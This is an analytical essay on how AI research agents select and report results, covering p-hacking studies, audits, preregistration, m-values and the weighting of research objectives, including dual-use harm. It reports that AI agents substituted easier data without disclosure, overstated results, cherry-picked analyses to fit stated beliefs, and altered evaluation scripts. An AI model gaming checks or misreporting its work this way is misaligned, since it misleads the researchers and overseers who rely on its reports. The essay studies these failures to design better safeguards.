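Selective reporting is an old problem. It means running many analyses and presenting only some of them because of their results. A researcher who keeps changing an analysis until it gives a significant result is p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which became famous for reporting, among other findings, that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalyzed its data until significant effects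 appeared. Journals retracted 18 of its papers, and its director, Brian Wansink, resigned.

### Selection built into the software

Some automated systems select results in a similar way without anyone asking them to. Machine-learning researchers usually fit methods to a training set, choose between them on a separate validation set, and use a third set, the test set, once for a final check. If they choose the method with the best test score instead, that score will tend to be too high, because it usually reflects chance as well as the method's quality.

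Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist for this mistake. For each of 20 projects, they picked five candidate results that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system's own scoring mechanism chose a candidate 200 times before the reversal and 200 times after.

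| System and candidate | Chosen with original scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| AI Scientist, best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist, worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% |

The reversed scores are artificial, and a careful researcher who saw a method do badly in validation but very well on the test would look for an error. The AI Scientist chose that method about half the time. In a normal run, the test score it reported for the method it chose would be accurate but a poor guide to how the method does on new data.

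In another experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a legitimate method should not have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the data with easier data of its own or used only part of the data, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes failed to mention the change. Both systems are from 2025, and newer ones may behave better, but any system that chooses what to report by its test scores will have the same weakness.

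### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Competent people can also reach different conclusions from the same data. In one study, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave three datasets to AI analysts. They ran 4,946 analyses using four language models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. An AI auditor read the full record of every run and passed 67% of them.

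Analysts given the most encouraging instructions supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than those given the most skeptical, depending on the dataset. Most of the difference came from asking for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 21% of those with skeptical instructions, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

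Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got opposite conclusions from agents without asking for any particular result. They gave the agents a short paragraph describing a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them to analyze the data "rigorously". The study also covered coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, looking at the results after each round, and then chose one of the 100 analyses to report.

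On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analyzed the same survey. Shuffling the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare narrowed the gap, but the agents still drew opposite conclusions.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each, and a majority approved 31. They read summaries about as detailed as a typical paper, not the full record, and agreed with one another only weakly. Their approval shows that a reader would have had trouble identifying the biased analyses, not that the analyses were good.

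The agents' records show how the bias arose. After the first round, the two groups had almost identical results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose an analysis to report. Their conclusions depended a lot on how they measured immigration. Using the number of immigrants already living in a country made a negative conclusion more likely, while using the number of new arrivals made a positive one more likely. Both measures are defensible, but agents with a favorable view of immigration used new arrivals more often.

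In one case, two agents saw nearly the same negative result. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence. The other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to control for them. That may well have been the better analysis, but an agent that applies such checks only to unwelcome results will tend to confirm what it already believes.

Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. For about $34, someone could order 20 reports and publish the one they liked best.

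### Why some agents looked honest

Asher and colleagues (2026) found agents to be more resistant in the Stanford report *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, where both coding agents resisted plain requests to p-hack. Miao and colleagues add that overcoming this resistance took explicit prompting, and that hinting at the desired direction caused only modest shifts.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code of the agents that had spent six days on unpublished research questions. They found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting work to make a conclusion look better. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught all five. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking.

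In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One model's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other's achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results.

These findings are compatible, partly because people asked the systems for different things. Developers train models to refuse obvious misconduct, such as a plain request for p-hacking. The agents with beliefs about immigration received no improper request, so they had nothing to refuse. In the systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the surrounding software supplied the test scores during selection, so the language model did not have to decide to cheat.

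The effect of a stated belief also depends on the task. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on the same immigration question and found that a stated belief hardly changed the agents' estimates or conclusions. These agents wrote a research plan first, and the researchers averaged all the analyses in each run instead of using one the agent had picked. They also compared a belief with no belief, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap. A stated belief probably biases results most when an agent can keep trying analyses and then choose which to report.

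A direct instruction had a much larger effect. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that supported it rose from 10% to 90%. Codex moved only from 3 supportive runs out of 20 to 5. Claude Code mostly drew a different conclusion from similar estimates, so checking only the estimates would have missed most of the problem. The title of *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), "factual" and "tonal".

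Researchers also disagree about what counts as misconduct. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, but selective reporting does not require deception. One expert who reviewed the agents' papers thought the results were clearly due to "post hoc choices", and some of the study's collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking. The evidence comes from only a handful of runs.

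Finally, some misleading reports are honest mistakes. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to let only the evidence determine the conclusion. Epoch's overstated write-ups could reflect a lack of either. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a lack of ability in *Fisher-R1*. An agent testing whether the number of mutations in a tumor is related to the tumor's purity noticed a few extreme data points, but still used a method that such points can distort. It reported a link that a more suitable test did not support.

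Researchers trained a small model mainly by rewarding it for correct p-values, and it outperformed GPT-5.4 on their set of 425 problems. This is a promising way to teach statistics. But each problem has one question and one reference answer, so the reward does not teach a model that runs 20 tests and reports one to disclose the other 19.

### Opening the logs

The obvious remedy is to publish the record of what a system did. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor to detect four faults in automated research: post-hoc selection, poorly chosen benchmarks, misused metrics and test data that had leaked into training. They used 200 examples for each fault, half of which had the fault. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For post-hoc selection alone, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%.

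This is good evidence that papers alone are not enough, although the researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier to detect than natural ones. The auditor also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a fault, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 78 of the faulty papers and 270 of the sound ones. Most of its flags would be wrong, so a person would have to check them.

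A log also cannot show what happened outside it. Someone who runs a system 20 times and submits the best run, with its complete log, has still reported selectively. Reviewers would need to know how many runs there were, and the company that provides the system may be the only party with a reliable count.

### Committing in advance

Preregistration means recording a hypothesis and an analysis plan before seeing the data. Human researchers have to be trusted not to look first, but an automated system's software can keep the data locked until the system has saved its plan.

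The plan should also include a rule for what would count as support. In 12 of the 20 runs where Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code to find favorable results, the plan had no explicit rule for reaching a conclusion. At least 10 of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis. Without a rule, the agent could describe mixed results as favorable and still follow the plan.

Liu suggests letting an agent search freely and then applying a fixed test to data the agent has never seen. In a trial, the false-positive rate was at most 5%, but the test detected only 25–28% of the real predictors. The harm of withholding a true finding therefore still matters in designing the rule.

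Ordinary preregistration works poorly if researchers can try out their methods before registering them, especially when a language model does the measuring. A researcher might ask a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment, reword the request until the answer is yes, and then preregister that wording. The result would even be reproducible, because the same model would probably give similar answers again.

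Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a model that does not exist yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible model families, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterward. They tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common, so the correct number was zero. In the other, models judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories, and the later day should have been chosen about half the time.

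One study tested 11 ways of setting up the analysis on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model about 73% of the time. In the study's preregistered experiment on a new model, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not do so again.

The protocol is easy to run and hard to cheat, but it only stops tricks that depend on the quirks of a particular model. In the calorie task, a set-up counted as a hack if the later day won at least 53% of the time. With 100 pairs of days, a model that guessed at random would reach that figure about 31% of the time. Some of the hacks that disappeared may therefore have been luck, which would make the protocol look more effective than it is. It also doesn't stop an agent from searching an existing dataset for a favorable analysis.

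### Reporting every analysis

A system can report all of its search instead of trying to prevent one. *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, by dyb, summarizes a working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres on how journals should respond when tests cost almost nothing. Its advice is to commit to the whole set of analyses in advance and "audit the ledger, not the survivor".

AI makes this practical because agents can record everything they try. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question, all of which had passed an AI review. About 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one. The spread shows that the answer depends heavily on the method, which a reader couldn't tell from any single report.

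But few people will read 4,392 results, and whoever decides which analyses to include can be selective too. Readers need a summary of how typical the reported result is.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose such a summary, the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It uses a large collection of reasonable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

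Suppose 1,000 analyses pass review, and 10 of them find an effect at least as large as the one in the report. The smaller share is 0.01, and doubling it gives m = 0.02. If 300 analyses found an effect that large, m would be 0.6. A low m-value means that few reasonable analyses give such an extreme result.

A p-value measures how unusual a result would be if there were no effect and the same analysis were run on new data. An m-value measures how unusual the result is among other analyses of the same data. A statistically significant finding, which has a low p-value, is typical of those analyses if its m-value is high. If its m-value is also low, the finding is significant only under an unusual choice of method.

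Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They have agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyze the data many times, record every attempt, and keep those that pass review. This cost about $100 for the immigration question. They used the results to check human teams' earlier published analyses. If those had been typical, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' own significant results.

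Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove it. Human experts may have had good reasons to use methods that the agents rarely tried, and about 20% of the human analyses used methods that did not appear in the agents' collection. The m-value also depends on the choice of agents, beliefs and prompts. Changing the agent made little difference here, since Claude Code and Codex agreed 93% of the time on whether a human result's m-value fell below 0.05.

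A more basic limitation is that a typical analysis can be wrong. If most agents ignored the extreme data points in the tumor example, the correct analysis would look like an outlier. A system rewarded for high m-values would learn to report whatever most analysts would find, including their shared mistakes. The m-value is therefore much more useful as a reason to recheck an analysis than as a target to maximize.

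### What a reporting objective should reward

A system that earned a point for every true sentence could run 20 tests, report only the one that was significant, and get full marks. Penalizing false sentences would not change this. A reporting objective has to compare the whole report with everything the system did.

A designer could measure the difference by asking two groups of reviewers how likely the main claim is to be true. One group would read only the report, and the other would also see the full record. In the example of the 20 analyses, careful reviewers would say about 80% in the first group and 28% in the second, and the designer would penalize the system for the 52-point gap. Under this rule, a report could still leave out software errors that did not affect the results. It could also withhold the details of a dangerous method if readers knew something was missing and the omission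 did not make the claim look stronger.

The two estimates would also agree if the report told readers nothing. An expert who worked with Kirgis and colleagues said an agent's paper was "dense and heavily hedged", so much so that it obscured the agent's findings. The objective therefore also has to reward clear and informative claims.

To be clear without overstating, Li (2026) suggests in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, a report should state both the claim that its evidence supports and the stronger claim that it does not. GNoME's developers, for example, could have written that calculations predicted 380,000 stable crystals, but did not show that chemists could make them or that anyone would find them useful. Readers often infer the stronger claim themselves, so saying that it is unsupported can matter as much as getting the first claim right.

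Jeffrey was right that one threshold cannot suit every reader. A laboratory might reasonably spend a day following up a result that has a 30% chance of being true, while a drug regulator would want far more certainty before acting on it. To let both decide, a report has to state how many analyses the system tried, how it chose among them, how much the results varied, and what rule it used to reach its conclusion.

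## Combining the goals into one objective

A research system can report every result honestly and still choose the wrong project. To choose well, it has to compare projects that differ in what they would explain, whom they would help and what harm they could do. The simplest way is to score each project on every goal and add up the scores, but the total depends on how much weight each goal gets.

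### Worth working on and likely to be true

*Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) follows Larry Laudan in separating pursuitworthiness, or how much an idea deserves further work, from acceptance. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, while pursuing it means developing it, applying it to new cases and testing it. As Fleisher (2022) argues in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, people can rationally pursue a theory that the evidence does not favor over its rivals, for example because it is easy to test or suggests new experiments. Some ideas are worth pursuing even though everybody knows they are false. Social scientists still learn from Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation, though nobody thinks it accurately describes a city.

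Duerr and Fischer build on Charles Peirce's view that choosing hypotheses is a problem of economics, because people can think of far more hypotheses than they have the resources to test. They would compare what a project is likely to add to science with the effort it takes. Laudan had suggested judging a theory by how fast it had recently been solving problems. By that standard, physicists in 1940 should have given up on general relativity, which made little progress between about 1925 and 1955. But few people were working on it, and the field later revived. A system that favored fast recent progress could make the same mistake with any neglected subject.

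### A weighted sum

Li proposes a formula for the value of a system's next action, such as an experiment, a simulation or an attempt at a proof:

value = α × prediction + β × causes + η × explanation + ρ × novelty + ζ × information − λ × cost − κ × risk

Suppose the action is an experiment that switches off a gene in mice to find out whether the gene affects a disease. The terms then mean roughly the following:

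- **Prediction** is how much better the system would predict later observations, such as which mice fall ill.
- **Causes** is how much the experiment would clarify what happens when someone intervenes, as opposed to which things merely occur together.
- **Explanation** is how much it would improve the account of how the gene acts.
- **Novelty** is how far it would go beyond known hypotheses.
- **Information** is how much it would reduce the system's uncertainty.
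- **Cost** covers the resources the experiment would use.
- **Risk** covers dangers and practical obstacles.

The Greek letters are the weights. The system adds up these values over a series of actions, with later actions counting for less, and looks for the strategy with the highest expected total. If later actions count for much less, strategies that produce quick results will tend to score higher.

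The formula has no term for importance to society, so measuring grains of sand could score well on prediction and information. A designer would have to add a term for what people need. Li also gives a second formula, which scores a hypothesis together with the claim the system intends to make about it. It adds points if the hypothesis predicts new data better than a rival and subtracts points if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. This formula partly accounts for truth and honest reporting, but the designer would have to set its weights too.

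The terms also overlap. An experiment that shows how a gene causes a disease would improve prediction, causal knowledge, explanation and information, so adding the terms would count one discovery four times. Lenat's program AM double-counted reasons in a similar way.

### Three invented projects

Suppose a system has the resources for only one of three projects. Project A is a routine catalogue, B is a search for the mechanism of a disease, and C is a dual-use technique, one with both peaceful and harmful uses. If C succeeds, it has a 1% chance of leading to harm worth 10,000 points. The numbers are invented, and a single value stands for all the benefits in Li's sum.

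| | A: catalogue | B: disease mechanism | C: dual-use technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value if it succeeds | 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Cost | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected value minus cost | about 0 | 15 | 31 |
| Also minus expected harm | about 0 | 15 | −29 |
| The same, with harm underestimated tenfold | about 0 | 15 | 25 |

A system that seeks certainty picks A, which is almost sure to succeed but hardly worth doing. A system that maximizes expected value minus cost picks C. A system that also subtracts expected harm picks B, because the expected harm from C is 0.6 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 60 points, which lowers C's score to −29. But if that system underestimates the harm tenfold, it subtracts only 6 points and picks C.

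A much smaller error would be enough, since C overtakes B once the estimated harm falls below 16 points, or about 27% of the true figure. Giving risk too little weight has the same effect. With κ = 0.25, C scores 31 − 0.25 × 60 = 16 and narrowly beats B. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell whether the system underestimated the harm or its designers gave risk too little weight.

A constraint against dual-use techniques would remove C before scoring, so the system would pick B no matter how badly it estimated the harm. The constraint would also rule out some good projects. If the real chance of harm were 0.1%, for example, C would be the best project by 10 points, but the system would still pick B.

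Constraints don't rank the projects they allow. In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2022) judge research by whether it breaks norms for asking and answering questions. Duerr and Fischer object that most projects have some fault and that such norms help little in choosing between them.

The table also gives failure no value, which is often wrong. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. If a failed attempt at B were worth 20 points, B would gain 0.8 × 20 = 16 points and score 31. It would then beat C even with the harm underestimated tenfold.

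### Where the weights come from

Li says the weights show how much the system values each goal, but doesn't say who should choose them or how. Their meaning also depends on the units. A quantity of information is about 1.44 times larger when expressed in bits than in nats, so a programmer who switches from nats to bits without adjusting ζ makes information count about 44% more.

Designers can set weights by hand, as Lenat did, or ask the public. They can also fit the weights to people's past choices, which is in effect what citation-trained rewards do. Duerr and Fischer suggest another method, in which an evaluator lists theoretical virtues, such as accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity, and assigns each a weight. The evaluator then uses the weights to score theories that scientists greatly admire, such as special relativity. If an admired theory scores poorly, the evaluator either changes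 the weights or reconsiders the theory, and keeps adjusting until the weights, the examples and the evaluator's general views about science fit together. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer (2026) extends this method to experiments, with virtues such as precision and a clear signal.

A developer could automate part of this by fitting weights to experts' judgments of past cases. But famous successes are a biased sample, because equally simple and elegant theories that failed are easy to forget. Duerr and Fischer's ideal evaluator also considers only the aims of science itself, so a developer could not use the weights to decide how much explanatory power would justify a 1% chance of disaster. They deny that fixed rules can replace an evaluator's judgment, and accept that competent evaluators may disagree.

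Some values may have no exchange rate between them, which philosophers call incommensurability. Suppose someone cannot choose between a project on the origin of the Moon and one on a mild skin disease. If the two were exactly equal in value, making the Moon project $100 cheaper would make it the better choice, but many people would still be undecided. A weighted sum cannot represent this indecision, because if two projects have equal scores, any saving on one gives it the higher score.

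Duerr and Fischer think an evaluator can weigh virtues without a common measure. A language model could likewise compare two projects in words, avoiding the false precision of a formula. But its priorities would then come from its training, and people could not easily inspect or change them.

Sometimes it may be best not to rank the options. Li describes a simulation, with made-up numbers, that compares seven approaches to AI research. It scores each field from 0 to 1 on how clear its goals are, and does not rank the approaches for fields that score below 0.45. A research system could use a similar rule to decide when to pass a choice to a person.

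### Letting many objectives vote

Zhang and colleagues reduced their dependence on any one formula by combining many. In their search for programs that solve large 3-SAT puzzles, a language model kept writing new objectives. The final collection had 42, including one that a person had written. The system combined them in five steps:

1. Each objective ranks all the programs.
2. For every pair of objectives, the system calculates Kendall's τ, which is 1 if their rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite.
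3. An objective's weight is its median τ with the others, or zero if the median is negative. The system multiplies this by 0.9 for each round that has passed since it added the objective. A median of 0.8 thus gives a weight of 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47, after five rounds.
4. A program's score is the weighted average of its ranks.
5. From time to time, a language model called the meta-agent compares the objectives with the research goal and can raise or lower their weights.

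The vote corrected at least one clear mistake. The human-written objective predicted speed on large puzzles from speed on smaller ones. It ranked one program second out of 414, although the search had tested that program only on puzzles with up to 320 variables. The vote ranked it 172nd before any adjustment by the meta-agent.

The search also produced much better programs. On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, the program ranked first in the vote typically needed about 655,000 steps to solve one. A tuned version of the original program had solved fewer than half of its puzzles after 25 million steps.

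It is less clear that voting was responsible. Zhang and colleagues ran further searches from the same starting program, each with 166 new designs. The table lists the largest puzzles that any program in each search could mostly solve.

| What guided the search | Variables |
|---|---|
| None (starting program) | 453 |
| Vote with the meta-agent | 1,280 |
| Vote without the meta-agent | 905 |
| Human-written objective, first run | 2,560 |
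| Human-written objective, second run | 640 |

The human-written objective produced both the best run and the worst. The better run produced the fastest program of all, which needed little more than half as many steps as the winning program from the vote on puzzles with 1,810 variables. Voting may give steadier results, but one or two runs of each kind are too few to tell. The meta-agent's judgment is also open to doubt, because in its last review, after the main search had ended, it set the human-written objective's weight to zero.

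Objectives can agree with each other without measuring the right thing. One group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the voting weight, and 90% after the meta-agent's adjustments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a well-informed majority from an echo chamber, and that the risk of an echo chamber is greater when one language model writes all the objectives.

Voting has a more serious problem when the objectives represent different goals rather than different measures of the same goal. Suppose expected value, novelty and likely citations all rank the three projects C, B, A, while safety ranks them A, B, C. The first three objectives each have a median τ of 1, but safety has a median τ of −1, so it gets no vote and the system picks C, the dual-use technique. Voting therefore seems best suited to cases like 3-SAT, where people agree on the goal and only the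 measurements are unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a meta-objective for judging the other objectives would have the same problem, because someone has to specify it and a system can game it too. In early trials with fewer restrictions, their agents altered evaluation scripts and picked out favorable results. An agent that writes objectives for a meta-agent to approve could similarly learn to describe bad objectives convincingly.

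### A portfolio of systems

A funder could also run several systems with different aims. The case for doing so draws on models of the division of cognitive labor, which describe how a community spreads its effort over rival approaches. Kitcher published an influential model in 1990, and the philosopher Michael Strevens developed the idea in 2003.

Suppose ten equally capable systems are trying to find the structure of a molecule, and exactly one of two methods can work. The first has a 70% chance of being the right one, and the second has a 30% chance. If *n* systems use the right method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^*n*.

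| How the systems choose | First method | Second method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses the method more likely to be right | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| A planner divides them as well as possible | 6 | 4 | 97% |
| Each competes for a prize for the first success | 7 | 3 | 96% |

If all ten systems used the first method, each would have about a 7% chance of the prize, but one that switched to the second would have a 15% chance. Systems therefore keep switching until none can gain by it, which happens when seven use the first method and three use the second. So in Kitcher's model, scientists who want credit can do better as a group than scientists who each follow the evidence. Strevens argued that the priority rule, which gives the credit to the first discoverer, helps science divide its labor in this way.

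The result depends on what the competitors know. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that such models behave very differently if two key assumptions are weakened slightly. These are, roughly, that everyone knows how many others work on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. AI systems on a shared platform could easily meet the first assumption, but nobody can reliably meet the second.

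Competition for credit also encourages fraud. The essay *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* suggests Kitcher could reply that fraud would ruin a scientist's reputation. A software agent has no career to lose, so its designers would need other checks. Having a planner assign work to the systems directly may be simpler, especially because copies of one model with one objective are likely to make the same choice.

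A portfolio is better suited to choosing which theories to pursue than which to accept, since a community can develop two incompatible theories at once without believing both. It also limits the damage from a bad set of weights, because no single set controls the whole budget. But a funder who gives 60% of the money to medicine and 40% to cosmology has still decided how much each matters. Penn and Bauer argue that support should change over time instead of depending on one fixed judgment of a project's worth. This would let funders correct a poor division of the budget, but they would still need a standard for judging which divisions are better.

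A portfolio is also vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because a single system that underestimates harm may choose C. Any safety constraint therefore has to apply to every system in the portfolio.

### Systems that propose while people choose

The last alternative is for systems to propose projects and people to choose among them. A system can remove some projects without weighting the goals, because nobody needs a project that is worse than another in one respect and better in none. If project D were the same as B but cost 8 points instead of 5, the system could drop it.

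This works less well as the number of goals grows. If 1,000 projects had random, unrelated scores on the seven terms in Li's sum, about 400 would pass this test. Someone would have to shorten the list further, and if a system did so using its own weights, it would already have made much of the choice.

Leaving the final choice to people lets them apply values they have never put into numbers, and change their minds when they see what is possible. But it doesn't remove the problems Khosrowi describes, such as recommendations that contain hidden values and researchers who accept recommendations without much thought. Human approval is also only a proxy for a project's value, so if developers reward a system whenever people accept its proposals, the system may learn to write persuasive proposals instead of finding good projects.

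People are more likely to notice a mistake if the system shows them each estimate as well as the total. In the example with underestimated harm, C looks like the best project because its total is 25. But a reviewer who saw that the system had put the expected harm of a dual-use technique at only 6 points could ask where that number came from.
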